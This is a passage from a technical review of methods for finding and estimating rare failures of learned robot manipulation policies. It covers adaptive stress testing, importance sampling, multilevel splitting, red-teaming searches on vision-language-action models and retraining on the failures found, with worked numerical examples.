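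Dawson and Fan give severity more influence. They weight each situation by its probability multiplied by e^J, where J is a cost. A failure that is a thousand times less likely gets the same weight if its cost is 6.9 units higher, since e^6.9 is about 1,000. Unlike maximal mode, this weighting has no ceiling. The balance depends on the units of J, so the tester still has to decide how much more harm offsets a given drop in probability.

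They tested the method mainly on problems such as drone formations and power grids. For each method they compared, they redesigned the system to withstand the failures it predicted, then checked the new design against 100,000 random situations. On these two problems, the check revealed a long tail of serious failures in designs based on local worst-case search or on random situations, although those designs had seemed to have none left. The sampling method predicted the worst results accurately. Spreading a search over likely and severe cases can therefore be safer than pursuing the nearest extreme one, even when the worst outcomes matter most.

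A tester can use representative samples to help explain ordinary behaviour and choose what to fix, and run a separate search for severe harm that can include situations the task distribution makes very unlikely.

### Searching for failures in large policies

Recent searches on vision-language-action models share RoCUS's aim but use different methods. They mostly look for failed tasks rather than jerky or unclear motion.

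Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, varied 25 numbers that describe a simulated tabletop scene, including the positions of objects, the camera and the lamp. Each method could try 800 scenes, with four rollouts per scene. The researchers counted a scene as useful if the policy failed in some rollouts but not all, because a scene in which it always fails may be impossible.

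Random sampling did poorly in two opposite ways. Scenes close to the benchmark's default settings were all similar and caused few failures in the two stronger models. Scenes drawn evenly from the whole permitted range were so strange that the policies usually failed every time. On average, 179 of these evenly drawn scenes were useful for testing π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST. A search that only maximised the failure rate found many useful scenes, but they clustered around a few configurations, much like the worst ten runs out of 20,000.

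The paper's own method, Q-DEG, rewards variety as well as failure. It sorts scenes into cells by the policy's internal activity at the start of a run, so scenes that the policy processes similarly share a cell. A new scene scores well if it causes more failures than expected for that cell, based on the search so far. On all three models, Q-DEG found more varied scenes than either random sampling near the defaults or the failure-maximising search, and it found the largest number of useful ones on π0.5.

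The team then trained each policy further on its own successful runs from these scenes. On new scenes from the same search, π0.5's success rate rose from 38 to 82 per cent, but its success rate on the benchmark's original tasks fell from 98.4 to 95.6 per cent. Q-DEG does not weight scenes by how likely they are, so a developer still has to judge which of its discoveries matter in practice.

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, argue that failures of these models are rare and clustered, and that random scenes can therefore understate the risk. Their method asks a simulated robot to pick up one of seven objects and learns from each result. After some random exploration, it generates a set of candidate scenes, and a statistical model estimates the probability of failure in each. The program runs the scene with the highest value of

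a × (probability of failure) + (1 − a) × (distance from earlier scenes)

with the distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight a starts near zero and rises to 0.85, so the search begins by exploring and gradually concentrates on likely failures. Because the statistical model is much cheaper than a rollout, the program can reject most candidates without simulating them, which would help RoCUS too.

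The success rate of the model GR00T-N1.6 fell from 64.4 to 34.7 per cent in these tests. The guided search chose scenes where failure was expected, so the lower figure is not a better estimate of how often the model succeeds. Random scenes give an unbiased estimate of the average success rate for the distribution they come from, but they can miss a small group of scenes in which the robot nearly always fails. A guided search is more likely to find that group.

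## Other ways to search for failures and estimate how likely they are

A tester has to decide what the search is for before choosing a method. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three aims. *Falsification* looks for any case in which the system breaks a rule, *most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failing case with the highest probability, and *failure probability estimation* estimates how often the system fails. For a robot that clears a table, falsification might show that it hits a wine glass if someone slides the glass into its path at the last moment. The most likely failure might be hitting a glass that starts behind a jug, and the failure probability might be one run in 8,000. A developer who wants to retrain the policy may instead want to collect failures that differ from one another.

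The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers the same kinds of search alongside formal methods, which reason mathematically about everything a system could do. Formal methods can prove that no failure exists, but Corso and colleagues consider large neural networks generally too big for them. The methods below therefore treat the robot as a black box. The tester chooses the inputs, runs a simulation and looks at the result.

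The inputs, called disturbances, can be anything the tester can vary, such as where a glass stands or how a person's hand moves at each moment. To find the most likely failure or estimate the probability of failure, the tester also needs a probability p(x) for each sequence of disturbances x. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* explains that these probabilities can come from expert knowledge or real-world data.

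### Pushing a rule's margin below zero

An optimiser can search for failures by minimising the robustness value, which is the margin by which a run satisfies a rule. It runs some cases, makes new ones similar to those with the lowest values, and stops when a value falls below zero.

Optimisers differ in how they choose the next case. Simulated annealing changes the current case at random and sometimes accepts a worse one, which helps it avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. CMA-ES, which Zhao's search for varied failures also uses, draws a batch of cases from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the best ones. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next case. This is useful when each run takes a lot of time or money, but the usual model works poorly with many variables or many runs.

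All of these methods work poorly when the margin doesn't indicate where the failures are. In the bowl-pushing rule described earlier, the score stays near 80 until the hand touches something, so runs without contact don't show an optimiser where to search. Using the hand's distance from the table instead of the contact reading would give the optimiser a slope to follow. Long runs are also hard to search because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly. For example, ten possible disturbances at each of 20 moments give 10²⁰ sequences.

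### Adaptive stress testing

An optimiser that only minimises the margin may return a failure that would never happen in practice, such as one in which a person's hand darts across the table ten times a second. Adaptive stress testing avoids this by rewarding likely disturbances. At each step of a simulated run, a learning program picks a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward. If the run ends without a failure, the program receives a fixed penalty. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most probable one.

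Suppose a run has ten steps, and at each step a person's hand makes an ordinary movement with probability 0.5, a small nudge with probability 0.2, or a violent jolt with probability one in a million:

| Disturbances | Result | Total reward before any penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary movements | No failure | −6.9 |
| Ten nudges | Failure | −16.1 |
| Nine ordinary movements and one jolt | Failure | −20.1 |

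The ten nudges are about 52 times as probable as the sequence with the jolt, so the program should settle on them. This only works if the penalty is larger than 9.2, the gap between −6.9 and −16.1. With a smaller penalty, the program earns more by leaving the robot alone. (Corso and colleagues print the formula as a cost to minimise, but the log-probability term has the sign of a reward.)

The tester needs a disturbance model and a simulator that can apply disturbances step by step. The learning program can be a tree search or a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Some versions need only the history of disturbances, not the simulator's internal state. Training can take many runs and is sometimes unstable. A fixed penalty is the same for a near miss and a wide one, so it helps to add the closest distance to the score.

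Even if a search finds the most likely failure, the overall risk may remain largely unknown. If a robot can fail in a thousand different ways, the most likely one may account for a very small share of its failures.

### Importance sampling

To estimate a failure probability, a tester can make dangerous situations common in the simulation and then correct for having done so. The tester draws N cases from a distribution q, in which failures are frequent, and gives each failure a weight of p/q, the ratio of its real probability to its probability in the test:

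estimated failure probability = (1/N) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failures

Suppose a person reaches across the table in one run in 1,000, and the robot hits them in a tenth of those runs and never otherwise. The true collision rate is then one in 10,000. If the tester makes the person reach across in half of 1,000 simulated runs, about 50 will end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. Without the weights, the estimate would be 5 per cent, 500 times too high.

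The typical error of this estimate is about 14 per cent. Ordinary random testing would need about half a million runs to be as accurate.

The method is fragile if q makes a cause of failure much rarer than it really is. Suppose the robot also always hits anyone who stands behind it, which happens in one run in 10,000, but q makes this happen only once in a million runs. The true collision rate is now two in 10,000. The 1,000 simulated runs will almost certainly miss the second cause, so the estimate will be half the true rate. If one such run does appear, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 10 per cent, which is 500 times too high. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a sign that q is poor. But the second cause is more likely never to appear, in which case every weight is 0.002 and the weights don't reveal the error.

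The ideal q contains only failures, in proportion to their real probability. The tester can't write it down in advance because it depends on the failure probability they want to estimate. The cross-entropy method approaches it by drawing cases from a simple distribution, keeping the worst 1 to 20 per cent, fitting a new distribution to them using the weights, and repeating. A simple bell curve may not fit failures in several separate places. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* instead samples failures with a diffusion model, which can represent much more complicated distributions.

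Testers can also test earlier versions of a learned policy saved during training. These fail more often, and often in related ways, so they can show where to look for failures of the final version. They are less useful for finding faults that appeared late in training.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate how often a robot touches a person, the tester can proceed as follows:

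1. Simulate 1,000 tasks drawn from the task distribution and record the smallest clearance in each.
2. Keep the 100 runs with the smallest clearances. The largest clearance among them becomes the first threshold.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
4. Change each copy slightly at random, several times, and reject any change that takes it back above the threshold. The changes must also respect the task distribution, as in the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm.
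5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero, which means contact.
6. Multiply the shares of runs that passed each level.

With five levels and a tenth of the runs passing each, the invented thresholds might be:

| Level | Smallest clearance (cm) | Share of runs that pass | Estimated probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
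| 3 | 6 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |

If the runs at each level were independent, the squared relative error at one level would be (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. The squared errors for the five levels add up to 0.045, so the overall relative error is the square root of that, about 21 per cent. Random testing would need about 2.2 million runs for the same accuracy.

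The figure of 5,000 runs is too low, because every attempted change in step 4 needs a new simulation. With ten attempted changes per copy at each of the four later levels, the total is 41,000 runs, which is still about 54 times fewer than random testing would need.

The copies are also not fully independent. If most survivors of the second level descend from three original runs, the later levels mainly explore variations on those three. Splitting can miss failures that give no early sign. If the arm sometimes lurches at people standing well clear of its usual path, a small change in the task may turn a wide miss into contact. The early levels would probably discard the tasks close to those failures, and the estimate would be too low. The 21 per cent does not include this kind of error.

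*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) makes copies differently, by keeping a surviving run up to the moment it first crossed the threshold and simulating the rest again. This saves work, but it needs a simulator that can restart from the middle of a run. Something random also has to happen after the restart, because a deterministic policy in a motionless scene would make every copy identical.

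*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses one method to find failures, identify the most likely one and estimate the overall probability of failure. The method repeatedly fits a statistical model that predicts where failures lie. The probability estimate therefore depends partly on how well the model predicts cases that nobody has simulated.

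### Searches on learned manipulation policies

Searches for failures in learned robot-arm policies have mostly tried to find varied ones. This work is often called red teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for weaknesses.

*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) tests robots by varying the wording of their instructions. GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, wrote five sets of instructions based on a picture of the scene and a short description of the task. The method kept the most varied set, tested the robot on it, and gave GPT-4o the instructions the robot had failed to carry out as examples for the next round.

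On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with 27 tasks, the policy 3D-Diffuser succeeded in 90 per cent of runs with the original instructions but in only 53 per cent with the generated ones. On the 18 tasks of another benchmark, RLBench, its success rate fell from 79 to 3 per cent. The larger model OpenVLA had to pick up a drink can from 25 starting positions, with four new instructions for each position, and its success rate fell from 76 to 30.8 per cent.

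Some of these failures came from faulty instructions. For a task labelled "push into drawer", one generated instruction was "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully." The robot completed the intended task in 7 per cent of runs, but a robot that followed the instruction perfectly would have failed too. Evaluators should therefore check that each instruction describes the task before counting failures. Most of the other published examples are reasonable requests, and the drop is large enough that a few bad instructions are unlikely to explain it.

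*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) predicted how changes to a real scene would affect a robot without making those changes. The researchers used an image-editing model to alter photographs from ordinary runs, for example by adding a person beside the table. They then measured how far each edited picture was from ordinary ones in the policy's internal representation. If a policy normally succeeds 65 per cent of the time, they set a threshold distance that 35 per cent of ordinary pictures exceed. If 90 per cent of the edited pictures exceed it, the predicted success rate is 10 per cent.

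They checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a real arm, covering two policies and 12 changes to the lighting, background, table height or nearby objects and people. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. They describe this as roughly the noise expected from about 20 trials per condition. That seems fair for the first policy, but such noise would average at most about 9 points, so the second policy's error is probably not just noise.

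The method's ranking of the changes was still useful. It correctly predicted that changing the table's height would matter more than having a person stand close to the table, which many engineers might not have guessed. The height change cut the first policy's success rate from about 65 to 10 per cent, while the person's presence made little difference. But the method can't detect changes that a camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object, and it uses only the first picture of each run.

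*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) also replaced most robot runs with predictions. It first ran a policy under a limited set of changes to colours, lighting and objects. A neural network then turned each scene into 512 numbers, so that runs with the same outcome lay close together. A second program learned to move through this space towards failures, with penalties for repeating itself or straying far from the recorded runs. At each step, it used the outcome of the nearest recorded run as its prediction instead of running the robot again.

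The researchers tested RoboMD on 500 pairs of cases, one a success and the other a failure. On three simulated tasks, it ranked the failure as riskier in 76 to 84 per cent of pairs. The best general-purpose vision-language model averaged 54 per cent, close to chance. On 21 changes that were not in its data, RoboMD's accuracy was 61 to 80 per cent, depending on the task. This is accurate enough for deciding what to test next, but each predicted failure still has to be confirmed with a real rollout.

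*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes in an object's shape that make a policy fail. It tests policies for grasping, precise insertion and opening drawers.

### Searching inside a video model

Building a detailed simulator takes a lot of work, so some researchers use a video world model instead. This is a neural network that takes recent camera images and a planned sequence of robot actions and generates a video of what might happen next. Each video starts from random noise, and different noise can lead to a different outcome. A bag of coffee beans dropped from a height might spill in one video and stay intact in another.

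*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for noise that produces a video of a bad outcome. The tester describes the outcome in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". A vision-language model judges whether the video shows that outcome, and the program adjusts the noise to make the answer "yes" more likely. A separate term keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because unusual noise can produce videos of impossible events.

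On 100 recorded failures from robot manipulation tasks, the search raised the share that the video model reproduced as failures from 54 to 94 per cent. The test included no successful runs, so it did not measure false alarms, and a method that generated a failure every time would have scored 100 per cent.

Seo and colleagues measured false alarms in a simpler experiment. They simulated a toy car that sometimes steered the wrong way, and worked out which of 5,000 action sequences could take it into a forbidden circle. The search found most of the dangerous sequences and wrongly flagged few of the safe ones. Without the term that kept the noise ordinary, it wrongly flagged many. This is encouraging, but coffee beans and cluttered tables are much harder to model than a car moving on a plane.

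A video model can also be unable to generate certain kinds of failure. Seo and colleagues tried to generate collisions with a driving model before it had trained on any, and even the guided search could not produce them properly. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies a related fault in robot video models, which it calls failure insensitivity. If a search with a video model finds no failures, that is therefore weak evidence that the policy has none, unless the model can reproduce known failures.

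### Searching for rough or unclear motion

Nearly all of these searches look only for failed tasks:

| Search | What it varies | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Karnik and colleagues | Wording of instructions | Task failure, plus a few examples of objects falling off the table |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Lighting, background, table height, nearby objects and people | Task failure |
| Sagar and colleagues | Lighting, colours, objects | Task failure |
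| *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* | Object shape | Task failure |
| Zhao and colleagues | Positions of objects, camera and lamp; colours | Task failure |
| Seo and colleagues | Noise in a video model | Any outcome described in words; tested on task failures and, for cars, events such as collisions |

Karnik and colleagues show that harmless instructions can lead to harm. In one example, the robot was asked to rotate a blue object slightly while keeping it in place, and it knocked something off the table. They give examples but don't report how often this happens.

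Unlike RoCUS, none of these studies searched for jerky or illegible motion. The older methods could do so with little change, because they only need a number for each run. For jerk, the margin could be a chosen limit minus the run's mean jerk. For legibility, it could be the probability that an observer model assigns to the true goal halfway through the reach, minus 0.7. Splitting suits near-collisions particularly well, since clearance falls gradually as a run becomes more dangerous. The methods that predict outcomes from single pictures would be harder to adapt, because one picture shows little about how smoothly the arm will move.

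### What a found failure proves

A failure found in simulation proves that the policy can fail under the simulator's physics, in a situation the tester allowed. One such failure refutes a rule without exceptions, such as "the simulated arm never touches a person", but not a limit such as "collisions in at most 2 per cent of runs".

When a search finds a failure, the tester should first run the same case again with new random numbers. Suppose a policy fails 5 per cent of the time in every scene, and a search tries 1,000 scenes once each. It will find about 50 failures, although none of those scenes is harder than the rest. If the tester reruns those 50 scenes, the robot will succeed in about 47 or 48 of them. A scene where the robot fails in eight attempts out of ten is much more worth investigating.

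The next step is to recreate the case on the real robot, because some simulated failures depend on errors in the simulated contact forces or on lighting that could not occur in the room. If the real robot doesn't fail, the tester should try a few nearby arrangements before dismissing the result, since the failure may happen with the glass two centimetres further left. In dangerous cases, a padded dummy can replace a person.

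Counting the failures in a guided search does not give a failure rate. Importance sampling and splitting correct for the search, but most red-teaming methods do not. A tester can still estimate how much one known cause contributes to the rate. If a glass stands behind the jug in one task in 500, and the robot hits it in 30 per cent of random trials of that arrangement, it causes a collision in about one task in 1,700. If both figures are right, the total collision rate must be at least that high, and undiscovered causes may make it much higher.

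### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. Random runs without failures put a statistical upper limit on the failure rate for the task distribution they were drawn from, but an optimiser's runs don't, because the optimiser chose them and may have spent most of its time in one harmless region.

Testers sometimes measure how well their cases cover the range of possibilities, for example by the size of the largest untested gap. This works with a few variables but quickly becomes impractical with more. The scenes in Zhao's search have 25 variables. Trying only a high and a low value for each would take about 34 million scenes, but only 800 were tested with each method. Even good coverage would leave out anything the tester did not vary, such as a wet floor or a worn gripper.

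A search that finds no failures is more convincing if the same search quickly finds failures in an earlier version of the policy, because this shows it can find at least that version's faults. A careful tester would also try several search methods and report the number of runs, the variables and their ranges, since "no failures found" could describe ten runs or ten million.

### Retraining on the failures

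To fix the failures they had predicted, Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions they expected to be worst, and trained the policy further on old and new data together. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under other lighting and background colours for which they had collected no new data.

Seo and colleagues reweighted existing demonstrations instead. They gave a demonstration a tenth of the weight of the others if its actions led to a failure in a steered video, even though it had succeeded when recorded. The success rate rose from 39 to 71 per cent, with 20 test runs per task.

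Sagar and colleagues retrained a cube-lifting policy on the failures RoboMD ranked highest, and its accuracy rose from 67.9 to 92.8 per cent. Training on all the known failures used about seven times as much data but reached only 85.5 per cent. Choosing the right failures may matter more than having many, although this comparison covers a single policy.

Improvement on the kind of cases used for training can greatly overstate the general gain. Zhao and colleagues tested the three policies they had retrained with Q-DEG on scenes from two other searches as well. Each cell shows the success rate before and after retraining:

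| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes from Q-DEG | 54.8% → 56.1% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 38.0% → 81.8% |
| From a search that only maximised failure | 27.9% → 29.8% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 55.0% → 58.0% |
| Random changes near the default | 29.2% → 48.7% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 77.4% → 88.1% |
| Original benchmark tasks | 96.8% → 89.6% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% |

π0.5 gained 44 points on scenes from the same search but only 3 on scenes from the failure-maximising search. OpenVLA-OFT improved by at least 20 points on all three sets of altered scenes, so its improvement looks much more general. π0-FAST improved clearly only on the random scenes and lost 7 points on the original tasks, a loss that could outweigh the gain if it will mostly perform those tasks.

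Developers therefore need new tests after retraining. The cases used in training can show whether the repair worked, but they no longer give a fair estimate of performance. Developers can search the retrained policy for faults that the training introduced. They also need to test it on random tasks from the original distribution to see whether ordinary performance has suffered. Any earlier estimate of the failure probability is out of date because it describes the old policy.

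The new tests should also include the behaviour measures. For each scene, Zhao and colleagues trained on the shortest successful run, because several different solutions to the same scene can confuse a policy that learns by imitation. But the shortest run may be one in which the arm took a shortcut and shoved a bowl aside, and their success criterion would not have excluded it.
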